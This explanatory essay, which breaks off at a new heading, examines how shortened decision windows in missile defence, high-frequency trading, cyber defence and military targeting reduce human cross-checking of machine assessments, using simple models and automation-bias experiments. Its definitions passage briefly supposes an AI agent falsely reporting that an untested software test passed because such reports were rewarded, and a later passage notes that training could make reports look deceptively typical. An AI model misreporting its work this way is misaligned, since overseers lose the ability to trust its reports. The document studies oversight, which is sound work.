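# Shrinking decision time in markets, cyber response and missile defence, and what it does to human checks on AI

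## What is decision-time compression, and how long do people have?

Decision-time compression is the shortening of the time people have to act on a machine's assessment, or to stop the machine from acting on it. It matters most in fields where computers already monitor events, sort information and recommend actions: missile defence, electronic trading, the defence of computer networks and, more recently, the choice of military targets. Someone who has a minute instead of an hour may only have time to read an assessment, not to compare it with other evidence.

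On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery (a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft) fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both of its crew. The battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which would have homed in on the battery's own radar. According to the accident summary that the UK Ministry of Defence released in May 2004, the battery's crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", and Patriot crews learn "to trust the Patriot system". If the battery's crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had time to read the computer's classification, but seeing the evidence against it meant tracking the aircraft for a few more moments and risking a hit if the classification was right.

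Time pressure only partly explains why the Patriot shot down the Tornado. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. One contributory factor he listed was a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge. The ministry's board of inquiry also faulted the rules of engagement and the Patriot computer's classification criteria, which were too generic for the known Iraqi threat. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot system was in autonomous mode and linked this to its communications suite.

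### The terms

A *decision window* runs from when a machine's assessment reaches a person to the last moment when acting, or stopping an action, still makes a difference. The Patriot crew's window was about a minute.

A *cross-check* tests the assessment against evidence that could show it to be false, such as the response to the coded radio challenge or a longer look at the flight path. It is most useful when it uses *independent evidence*, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the assessment. Reading the same label on a second screen does not provide independent evidence.

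A *misleading output* is an AI output that leads its reader to believe something false, whether through error, outside manipulation or deception by the system. The label on the Tornado was an error. Manipulation would be an enemy painting a pattern on a truck so that an image classifier labels it a bus. Deception would be an AI agent reporting that a software test passed when it had never run the test, because such reports had been rewarded in training. Someone with a minute to read the screen is unlikely to be able to tell which of these has happened.

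*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having seen it. For example, a network analyst might cut off a server because a detector flagged it, even though the log open beside the alert shows a scheduled backup. When a system is reliable and nothing contradicts it, a crew is usually right to follow its advice, so following advice is not in itself a sign of bias.

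The *default action* is what happens if the person does nothing before the deadline, and it depends on the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves, as when a missile crew must order the launch. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when a security program warns that it will disconnect a laptop in sixty seconds unless an analyst clicks "cancel". With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the individual act. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* cites automated air defences, which can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that a person set in advance. Permission to act within such limits is an *advance authorisation*.

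A crew in the loop must approve each launch, so running out of time lets a real missile through. When the crew is on the loop, the system fires unless they stop it, so if they run out of time, it launches in response to a false alarm.

### Four causes of short windows

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Their example of induced scarcity is a military hierarchy that presses its staff to keep pace with a computer. The distinction is useful, but two of the four causes below do not fit it neatly.

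The clearest cause is the physics of the threat. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a flight time of about 2 to 20 minutes after the engines burn out for ballistic missiles with ranges of 100 to 3,500 kilometres. It also describes how a ship's defenders lose options as incoming cruise missiles become faster, more agile and harder to detect. With enough time, they fire, check the result, and fire again only if they need to. With less time, they fire twice without checking, then they can fire only once, and in the worst case they cannot fire at all. The check is meant to save interceptors rather than catch false alarms, but it is the step at which the defenders learn something, and they lose it first when time is short.

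Policy can change how much of a missile's flight time people get as warning. Israel National News reported that Israeli systems detected launches from Lebanon between 15 seconds and a minute and a half before the sirens sounded. It also reported that, after a review, the military's Home Front Command moved 58 border communities from an immediate warning to a 15-second one, and six more to 30 seconds. The command later gave the resort city of Eilat 90 seconds, a minute more than before, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF triples warning time for rocket attacks on Eilat to 90 seconds*. People use this time to reach a shelter, not to judge a computer's output, but the example shows that even when physics limits the time available, some of it can go unused.

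When only the first to act wins, a faster opponent leaves less time to decide. When a share price moves on one exchange, offers at the old price remain elsewhere for an instant, and trading firms race to take them before their owners cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified these races in nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, using the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, and the most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

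Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes how some trading firms now start sending an order while the message that should justify it is still arriving, because the first bytes hold a place in the queue. In July 2020 the group's derivatives exchange, Eurex, set up a dummy address to which firms can divert a partly sent order if the rest of the incoming message gives them no reason to trade.

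An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in a cyberattack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The piece argues that requiring a person to make the decision limits the whole response cycle to human speed, while an adversary may not accept the same limit.

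A single trader or defender can no more remove this scarcity of time than change a missile's flight time, because anyone who slows down alone loses. Those who write the rules may be able to remove it. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the trading race to exchanges that treat time as continuous and handle orders one by one. They say frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and match them together, would end the race. No comparable rule-maker governs hostile states or criminals.

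Organisations also shorten decision time by choosing to work faster. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call about Israeli targeting in Gaza after October 2023. One anonymous source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system named Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the same reports, the system erred in roughly 10% of cases. Another source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. This testimony is anonymous, and the chapter refers to "alleged" use. If the testimony is accurate, the twenty-second checks resulted from the organisation's own pace rather than from a missile in flight or a faster rival.

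The concern has since spread to American practice. War on the Rocks reports that the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude model, helped generate and rank targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

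Too many decisions at once can shorten the window for each even when none is urgent. One of the Gaza sources said that automation had raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". A single reviewer working eight hours could give each of a hundred targets nearly five minutes, so volume alone does not force reviews down to twenty seconds, although the daily total and the twenty-second figure may concern different systems. Queues and a fast tempo usually occur together, but a queue calls for more reviewers or fewer alerts, while a fast tempo calls for different orders and incentives.

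Policy can do most about tempo and workload, which an organisation can change by itself. It can change an opponent's speed only through rules that bind the opponent too, and it can ease the physical limits only slightly, through earlier detection or quicker relay of a warning. Military planners hope that AI will give leaders more minutes in a nuclear warning by processing sensor data faster. Amoroso and colleagues answer that even a very accurate system can report an attack that is not happening, so someone must verify its output, and the verification may use up the minutes saved. They don't estimate how much time AI would save or how much verification would take. Older warning systems needed verification as well, so only the extra checking that AI requires should be counted against the time it saves, and the amount will depend on how opaque the AI is.

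### How long the windows are

The cyber figure in the table is *breakout time*, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. Defenders who act on an alert within that time can confine the damage to one machine. CrowdStrike sells security products on the promise of a fast response, so it has an interest in the figure being alarming. The missile figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* and concerns the FROG-7, a short-range missile that Iraq fired in 2003.

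| Field | What the clock measures | Time | What a person could do in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading, London, 2015 | The winner's most common lead over the first loser (Aquilina and colleagues) | 5–10 millionths of a second | Nothing |
| Derivatives trading, Eurex, 2025 | Minimum time between price data going out and an order arriving (Deutsche Börse) | 2.8 millionths of a second | Nothing |
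| Short-range missile, Iraq, 2003 | Time to detect and engage a FROG-7 (Arms Control Association) | Roughly 90 seconds | Read, decide, perhaps make one quick check |
| Computer intrusion, 2025 | Breakout time, a vendor's figure (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Several checks in the average case, barely a reading in the fastest |
| For comparison: noticing and responding | Pressing a button at an expected signal (rule of thumb) | About a quarter of a second | |
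| For comparison: understanding | Reading a 40-word alert (rule of thumb) | About 10 seconds | |

The two human figures are textbook orders of magnitude for a rested adult who is expecting the task, not measurements of operators at work. The reading time assumes about four words a second. A tired analyst on the two-hundredth alert of a shift will be slower, and a practised radar operator who recognises a familiar symbol will be faster. Neither figure includes time for a cross-check, which varies too much for a general number to be useful. It takes a second or two if the other evidence is already on the screen, and hours if someone has to reach a colleague who is asleep.

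The times in the table also overstate how long people have to decide. Each is measured from an event or from a message leaving an exchange, but a person can't start deciding until an assessment reaches them. Sensors, software and communications use part of a missile's 90 seconds before anyone sees a track. An intruder's average of 29 minutes begins at first access, so if the alert appears after 20 minutes, the analyst has nine left. That average is also falling quickly. CrowdStrike describes it as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

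At the speeds in the trading rows, people cannot judge individual orders. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp explain in *Nanosecond Microstructure* that the fastest firms use chips that apply simple rules, such as a price threshold, and cannot run complex algorithms. People can still set the rules beforehand and halt the program afterwards. In a window of tens of seconds to a few minutes, a person can take part in the decision and sign off on it, but cannot test what the machine has reported.

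### The claim under test

The claim is that if the AI, its rate of misleading outputs and the people involved all stay the same, a shorter decision window will let a larger share of the misleading outputs lead to action before anyone catches them. That share is the *pass-through rate*, which the next section calculates. The claim does not depend on the AI becoming less accurate under time pressure, and it does not imply that every short window ends badly.

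Several findings would count against it. Experiments might show that hurried people follow wrong advice no more often than unhurried people, or even less often, if pressure makes them fall back on their own judgement. Extra time might also not help, because people with ten minutes accept the machine's verdict as readily as people with one, or because the only available check uses the same faulty data. In either case, the length of the window would matter much less than training or access to independent evidence. The Tornado inquiry is consistent with that reading, since it criticised the classification criteria and the rules of engagement as well as a doctrine of firing early.

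One could also accept the claim but dispute its importance. If people working without the machine under the same deadline make more mistakes than the machine passes on to them, using it may still be better, even if they let a large share of its mistakes through. Settling this requires knowing how often hurried people make mistakes without the machine, which accident reports rarely include.

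## How does a deadline remove the chance to catch a misleading output?

Checking a machine's assessment takes six steps. Suppose security software alerts a network analyst that a thief is using a payroll clerk's password to copy files, and recommends locking the clerk's account. The analyst must notice the alert and understand it. She must find a second source, perhaps by phoning the clerk, and compare what she learns with the alert. Finally, she decides whether to believe the alert, and acts.

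If she has only fifteen seconds, she still has to notice the alert, understand it and act, because without any one of these she would do nothing. She can skip the phone call and the comparison and still lock the account in time, so she drops those two steps first. They are also the steps most likely to show her that the alert is false. She can still accept or reject the alert, but she has nothing to check it against.

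As time runs short, the analyst will probably switch to easier checks before she stops checking. With a few minutes she can phone the clerk, with half a minute she can open the login record, and with less than that she can glance at the risk score beside the alert. But the software produced the risk score and may have drawn on the same login record. The quickest evidence to reach is often the least independent of the software, so a shorter window tends to make checks worse as well as fewer.

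Laboratory work on urgent eye movements fits this order. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which choices ranged from random to fully informed, depending on how long the subject could view the evidence. Preparation of the movement started early regardless. Time pressure reduced the time for viewing the evidence but left the preparation unchanged. Moving one's eyes is far simpler than judging a radar track, so this is weak evidence of what happens in a control room.

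### How many checks fit

A small model shows how the loss of checks adds up. Let T be the decision window, t0 the time needed to notice and understand the assessment, and tc the time each check takes. Let d be the chance that one check exposes a misleading output. The number of complete checks that fit is

n = floor((T − t0) / tc),

where "floor" means rounding down, because half a phone call settles nothing. (If T is shorter than t0, n is zero.) A misleading output gets through only if every check misses it, so

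pass-through rate = (1 − d)^n.

In an illustrative example with invented values, an operator needs 10 seconds to understand an alert and 20 seconds for each check, and each check has a 0.7 chance of exposing a misleading output. With 100 seconds, the operator can make four checks, and the chance that a misleading output gets through is 0.008. That chance rises to 0.09 with 60 seconds, which allows two checks, and to 0.3 with 30 seconds, which allows one. With 25 seconds, the operator has no time for a check, so every misleading output gets through.

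Cutting the window from 100 seconds to 60 raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, while cutting it from 30 seconds to 25 raises it by 70. Real checks vary in length, so the real curve would slope where this one jumps, but it would still be steepest around the point where the first check stops fitting. Near that point, saving a few seconds on other steps matters a great deal. If a clearer display let the analyst understand the alert in 5 seconds instead of 10, one check would fit into the 25-second window and the rate would fall from 1 to 0.3.

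The model assumes that an unchecked assessment leads to action. If the default is instead to hold fire, a crew with a 25-second window would not launch at either false alarms or real missiles.

The model also leaves out the risk that a check wrongly contradicts a true warning. Suppose each check does this 5% of the time, and the crew holds fire at the first contradiction. The crew would then ignore 5% of true warnings with one check and 19% with four, so it might reasonably stop after two checks even with unlimited time.

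The number of wrong actions is the pass-through rate multiplied by the number of misleading outputs. Misleading outputs can be numerous where harmless objects far outnumber threats, as friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003.

Longer windows help most when people use the time they have, and often they don't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10 cents for the ball, but then the total would be $1.20. Checking this takes a few seconds and needs no second source, yet about half of the students at top American universities give the wrong answer, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. The paper explains that checking an intuition takes effort, and people skip it sometimes because it is hard and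 sometimes because they can't be bothered. So people may carry out fewer checks than the model's n, which is the largest number that fit in the window.

### Errors that every source shares

So far each check has had its own fresh chance of exposing the falsehood. That fails when the sources are wrong for the same reason. Let c be the share of misleading outputs that every available source would confirm. No amount of checking catches those, so

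pass-through rate = c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n.

| Decision window | Checks that fit | Rate if no errors are shared (c = 0) | Rate if c = 0.2 | Rate if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 4 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 25 seconds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When sources share a fifth of their errors, four checks miss 21% of misleading outputs. An hour of checking would lower that to just 20%, because extra time helps only where the evidence is independent.

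Whether more time or better evidence helps more depends on the starting point. At 60 seconds with c = 0.2, another 40 seconds would lower the rate from 27% to 21%, while halving c would lower it to 18%. At 30 seconds, doubling the window would lower the rate from 44% to 27%, while halving c would lower it only to 37%. With these numbers, more time helps more in the shortest windows, and more independent evidence helps more once there is time for a couple of checks. If haste pushes people towards evidence that comes from the machine itself, c rises as T falls, and cutting the window from 60 seconds to 30 could raise the rate from 27% in one column to 65% in the next.

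People also need independent evidence to catch a misleading output. A coded radio reply from the Tornado could have exposed the Patriot computer's mistake, but the equipment was out of order, so the battery received no reply, just as it would have received none from a real missile.

A second AI may not catch a misleading output, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random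 errors.

Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A more accurate second model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to repeat the first model's. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, and the graders marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves.

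Polling many models doesn't reliably catch a misleading output. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted it.

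These percentages can't be used directly as c, because c also depends on how often the second model fails on the questions the first one got wrong. If it fails on half of those questions and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the two models share 30% of the first model's errors. Exam questions also differ greatly from radar tracks, and two systems that read different sensors might share fewer errors than two language models trained on much the same text.

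Shared error also makes people too sure. Suppose one output in ten is misleading, checks never contradict a true output, and four checks have all come back clean. Someone who thinks the sources are independent will put the chance that the output is misleading at about 1 in 1,100. If c is really 0.2, the chance is about 1 in 45. Kahneman and Klein warn of this overconfidence. They point out that confidence often depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" makes people too confident.

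### Advice as a head start

A count of checks records only whether each one was done. People can also do a check badly, by settling for less evidence than they would normally want. Psychologists have studied this for over a century. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the work on choices back to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. The pattern also appears in other animals. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), 32 rats watched flashes on two sides and chose the side with more of them, over more than 514,000 trials. The rats could answer whenever they liked, and most did better when they waited longer.

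The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*, which grew out of wartime statistics on when to stop sampling a batch of goods. Evidence for and against an answer adds up over time, starting from a neutral zero. It drifts towards the truth at an average rate v, with random noise of size s. The person chooses when the total reaches a bound, which lies at a distance a above zero for the right answer and the same distance below zero for the wrong one. The chance of an error is

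1 / (1 + exp(2av / s²)).

With v and s both equal to 1, raising the bound a from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from 0.12 to 0.02, but the decision takes about two and a half times as long. In many versions of the model, hurrying means only lowering the bound, although Heitz notes that some researchers now think other things change as well. Lowering the bound can be sensible, because one particular bound earns the most reward over time, and people in experiments come close to it. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that accurate decisions are ineffective if they take too long.

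A machine's advice can enter this model as a head start. *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* models cues in this way. A valid cue moves the starting point towards the right answer, and an invalid one moves it away. Misleading advice resembles an invalid cue. If it moves the start by a distance b towards the wrong bound, the chance of an error becomes

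(exp(2bv / s²) − exp(−2av / s²)) / (exp(2av / s²) − exp(−2av / s²)).

With b = 0.5 and the other values as before, the error rate rises from 0.12 to 0.36 at a = 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 at a = 2. Although the advice is equally misleading in both cases, a person with the higher bound takes in enough evidence to outweigh it. With the bound lowered to 0.7, the error rate reaches 0.65, so a hurried person would do worse than chance. Simulations in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* confirm that a fixed head start for one side can push accuracy below chance when the other side is correct.

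Misleading advice might instead bias how a person reads each new piece of evidence, and then extra time would help less. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* distinguishes a bias in the starting point from a bias in the drift, which keeps adding to the total for as long as the person deliberates. Suppose the advice cuts the drift towards the truth from 1 to 0.3. The error rate is then 0.35 at a = 1, about the same as with the head start, and still 0.23 at a = 2. If the advice biases the person's reading of the evidence so strongly that the drift turns negative, longer deliberation makes errors more likely.

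Anchoring, a bias that Kahneman and Klein describe, suggests that an operator who has read "missile" on the screen may then search for signs of a missile. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of the average price than people who first consider $30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect a difference of about $35,000. The high number brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind and the low one brings Volkswagens, so the anchor changes which evidence people retrieve before they begin to weigh it.

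A person facing a deadline can also give up on the evidence and guess. In experiments that Heitz recounts, Yellott set time limits on an easy colour task, and people's answers looked like a mixture of fast guesses and considered choices. Swensson then used a harder task and excluded the probable guesses, and the accuracy of the remaining answers still varied with the time people took. Hurried people therefore seem to skip the evidence sometimes and settle for less of it at other times, and when they skip it, they can use a machine's verdict as their guess.

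The drift-diffusion figures, like those for the pass-through rate, illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. Researchers fit the model to choices that take around a second, and it assumes a steady stream of evidence, which a crew that phones another unit does not have. Experiments can show which of the two biases machine advice produces, because each leaves a different pattern of response times.

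### Can experts do without the check?

Experienced people often act well in seconds without visibly deliberating. If they don't need to deliberate, a deadline that prevents it should do little to worsen their decisions.

The best-known evidence comes from firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents, and analysed 156 decisions where the officers could have acted differently. The officers made 78% of these decisions in under a minute. In over 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew at once how to respond. They compared options in fewer than 12%. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* shows the same pattern in air defence. It draws on interviews with 31 experienced operators of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence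 system, who produced 95% of their courses of action by recognition.

This is good evidence that experts rarely compare options, but the firefighters did test whether the situation was what it seemed. One officer believed he had found the seat of a fire and watched for the white smoke that appears when water is putting it out. After about 30 seconds without seeing any, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was. Another led his crew into a burning house and sprayed the apparent source at the back, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. Recognition saved these men the time it takes to choose a plan, but they still needed time to see whether the fire behaved as they expected.

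The interviews are also limited evidence of good judgement. They rest on the officers' memories, and Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided but didn't measure how often they were right. When officers faced a fire at an oil pumping station that was outside their experience, they slowed down, consulted one another and took hours over some decisions, which a missile crew in an unfamiliar situation can't do.

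Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting the failures of intuition, to establish when quick judgements deserve trust. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They trust a fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse far more than a trader's sense of where a share price is heading. They think warfare meets the first condition because it offers valid cues despite its uncertainty. But few missile crews see enough real attacks to meet the second, and an exercise can teach only the errors that its designers thought of.

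How the cues reach the expert also matters. The firefighter felt the heat and noticed the quiet himself. An operator who sees a radar track through a computer's label has only the cues that the computer passes on. If the label is wrong, skilled recognition will quickly produce a response that fits the label rather than the real situation. The operator won't feel any difference, because according to Kahneman and Klein a mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one.

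People who are skilled at a task may not be skilled at spotting deception within it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert in figures such as accounts receivable but much less good at detecting fraud. The firefighter was warned by a mismatch between what he expected and what he felt, but an enemy who manipulates an AI will try to avoid such a mismatch by making its output look typical. Training that rewards convincing reports could unintentionally have a similar result.

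So the objection holds for experts who can perceive the situation directly, have practised on many similar cases with clear feedback, and face a falsehood that breaks a familiar pattern. Training may make it hold in more cases. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) describes critical-thinking strategies that supplement recognition when time is short. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) turns a model of such skills into a training method and tests it experimentally.

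In the pass-through model, expertise shortens both the time needed to understand an alert (t0) and the time needed for each check (tc). An expert who takes 3 seconds to understand an alert and 7 for each check can fit three checks into the 25-second window that left the first analyst with none. The pass-through rate then falls from 1 to 0.03. If a fifth of the errors are common to every source, the rate falls only to 0.22.

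## What do experiments show about people who take machine advice in a hurry?

The pass-through rates given so far use invented values. Experimenters have measured something close to them by giving people machine advice, some of it wrong, and limiting their time to decide. In most of these experiments, people rely more on the machine when hurried. It is less certain that they follow more of its wrong advice, which is what the pass-through rate measures. If the machine is usually right, relying on it more can improve a person's decisions.

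### Whose answer comes first

The clearest rise comes from logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Participants chose one of five medicines for each alien, based on its symptoms and its own rules about which symptoms call for which medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked but was not the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason for each recommendation.

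Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. To create time pressure, the experimenters showed a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, although late answers still counted.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clock. Swaroop and colleagues measured *over-reliance*, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant followed. Among people who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 0.41 without the clock and 0.59 with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Among people who answered first, it was 0.36 without the clock and 0.44 with it, a difference the researchers call marginal.

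These figures probably overstate how often the AI misled people with false advice. Half of the poor recommendations were for medicines that did work, so someone who checked one of these against the rules would have found that it fitted and might have stopped there. The measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. Hurried people without an AI scored 0.51, compared with 0.66 for unhurried people, so some of the extra errors people made in a hurry would have matched the AI's anyway.

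In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose from 0.51 to 0.56, which could be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept up the same pace after it disappeared, so the "unhurried" blocks contained a lot of hurried work. They therefore put each person in only one condition in the second experiment.

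The order of advice and judgement also mattered in a study of luggage screening. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with an unreliable one. The shorter time hurt the performance of people working alone. It also hurt those who received the aid's advice before inspecting the image, but not those who received it afterwards.

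Later papers cite this study for different conclusions. One cites it as a case of hurried people relying less on the machine, and another as a case of them agreeing with many of its mistakes. Both could be right, since hurried people can follow a lot of wrong advice and still follow less of it than they would if they had more time.

Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues, who always showed the AI's advice after people had given a first answer, and separately shortened the time before and after the advice. Less time to study the problem did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites a similar result, perhaps from the same experiment: people with more time to decide were more likely to give up their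 first answer and accept the AI's.

Most of these results would make sense if people under a deadline tend to stay with whatever answer they already have. People who see the advice first would start with the machine's answer and need time to find a reason against it, while those who have already committed to their own answer would need time to be persuaded to change it. Advice would then work like the head start in the drift-diffusion model only when it arrives before the person has formed a view.

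### What hurried experts did

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, a figure that laboratories need before they run certain genetic tests. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate beside each one. The estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half the images and sometimes badly wrong on the rest.

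Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Ten seconds was the average time of the fastest person in a trial run, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same experiment. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still enter an estimate late.

The experimenters scored reliance from 0, for an expert who ignored the AI's figure, to 1, for one who adopted it. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a rise. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the data with a stricter two-tailed test and got averages of 0.48 and 0.54, with p = 0.017.

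The difference is also small. An expert who first said 40% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would, on average, end up at about 50% without the countdown and 51% with it.

This score ignores the direction in which an estimate changed. An expert whose second estimate differed from the first only by chance would also score above zero, and hurried estimates may vary more. The 2026 paper also reports a model that accounts for direction. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's figure in the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This also suggests that experts relied more on the AI when hurried, although the paper reports no test of whether the two AI weights differ by more than chance.

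These numbers cover good advice as well as bad. To count harm, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. Nineteen of those cases came with the countdown and nineteen without it, so time pressure made no difference on this measure, which is the closest to the pass-through rate.

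That result is weaker than it looks, because with only nineteen cases on each side, a true rise of half or a fall of a third could easily have gone undetected. The 7% is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have followed more than 7% of the misleading outputs. When experts did follow wrong advice, those in a hurry ended up further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points rather than 19. These cases are also few and vary widely, so chance could account for the gap.

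The experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 estimates, and 29 of those changes corrected a mistake. When their own estimate was wrong, they gave the AI's figure more weight if it was close to theirs (0.60) than if it was far away (0.43). So errors that the expert and the AI shared were the easiest to miss. Under the countdown, experts relied more on the AI overall, and whether it agreed with them mattered less.

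### When following the machine is the better bet

Relying more on a machine under time pressure makes sense if the machine is more accurate than a hurried person. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants search for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

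In the alien puzzles, seeing the AI's advice first helped hurried people about twice as much as unhurried people. It raised the hurried score by 0.23, from 0.51 to 0.74, and the unhurried score by 0.11, from 0.66 to 0.77. Blindly copying the AI would have scored 0.70, which is slightly better than unhurried people did alone and much better than hurried people did alone. Hurried people gained more from the advice even though they went along with a poor recommendation on about 24% of all puzzles, compared with about 16% for unhurried people.

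The pathologists' results lean in the same direction. The AI brought their estimates 1.8 percentage points closer to the truth without the countdown and 3.1 points closer with it, but the difference between the gains is not statistically reliable.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants matched faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The system helped them most under the greatest time pressure, when they were also most likely to change their decision to match its answer. This counts against the idea that hurried people stick with their own first answer, unless participants saw the faces too briefly to form much of one. Hurried participants were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could have missed a real increase.

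Even with the system's help, these participants never matched the accuracy of the system alone. Rieger and Manzey found much the same in most of their luggage conditions. People overruled good advice often enough to cancel out the benefit of catching bad advice, and they still did so under time pressure.

People can do slightly worse with an aid than without one. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports accuracy of 86.3% with automation and 88.3% without it. Time pressure lowered accuracy more, from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because hurried screeners missed more of the dangerous items.

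So the rise in over-reliance is not by itself a reason to avoid using a machine under a deadline. But the benefit depends on the machine being about as accurate in use as it was in testing. A hurried crew that has correctly learned to follow a good system will follow it just as readily after an enemy has found a way to fool it.

### Do explanations make up for lost time?

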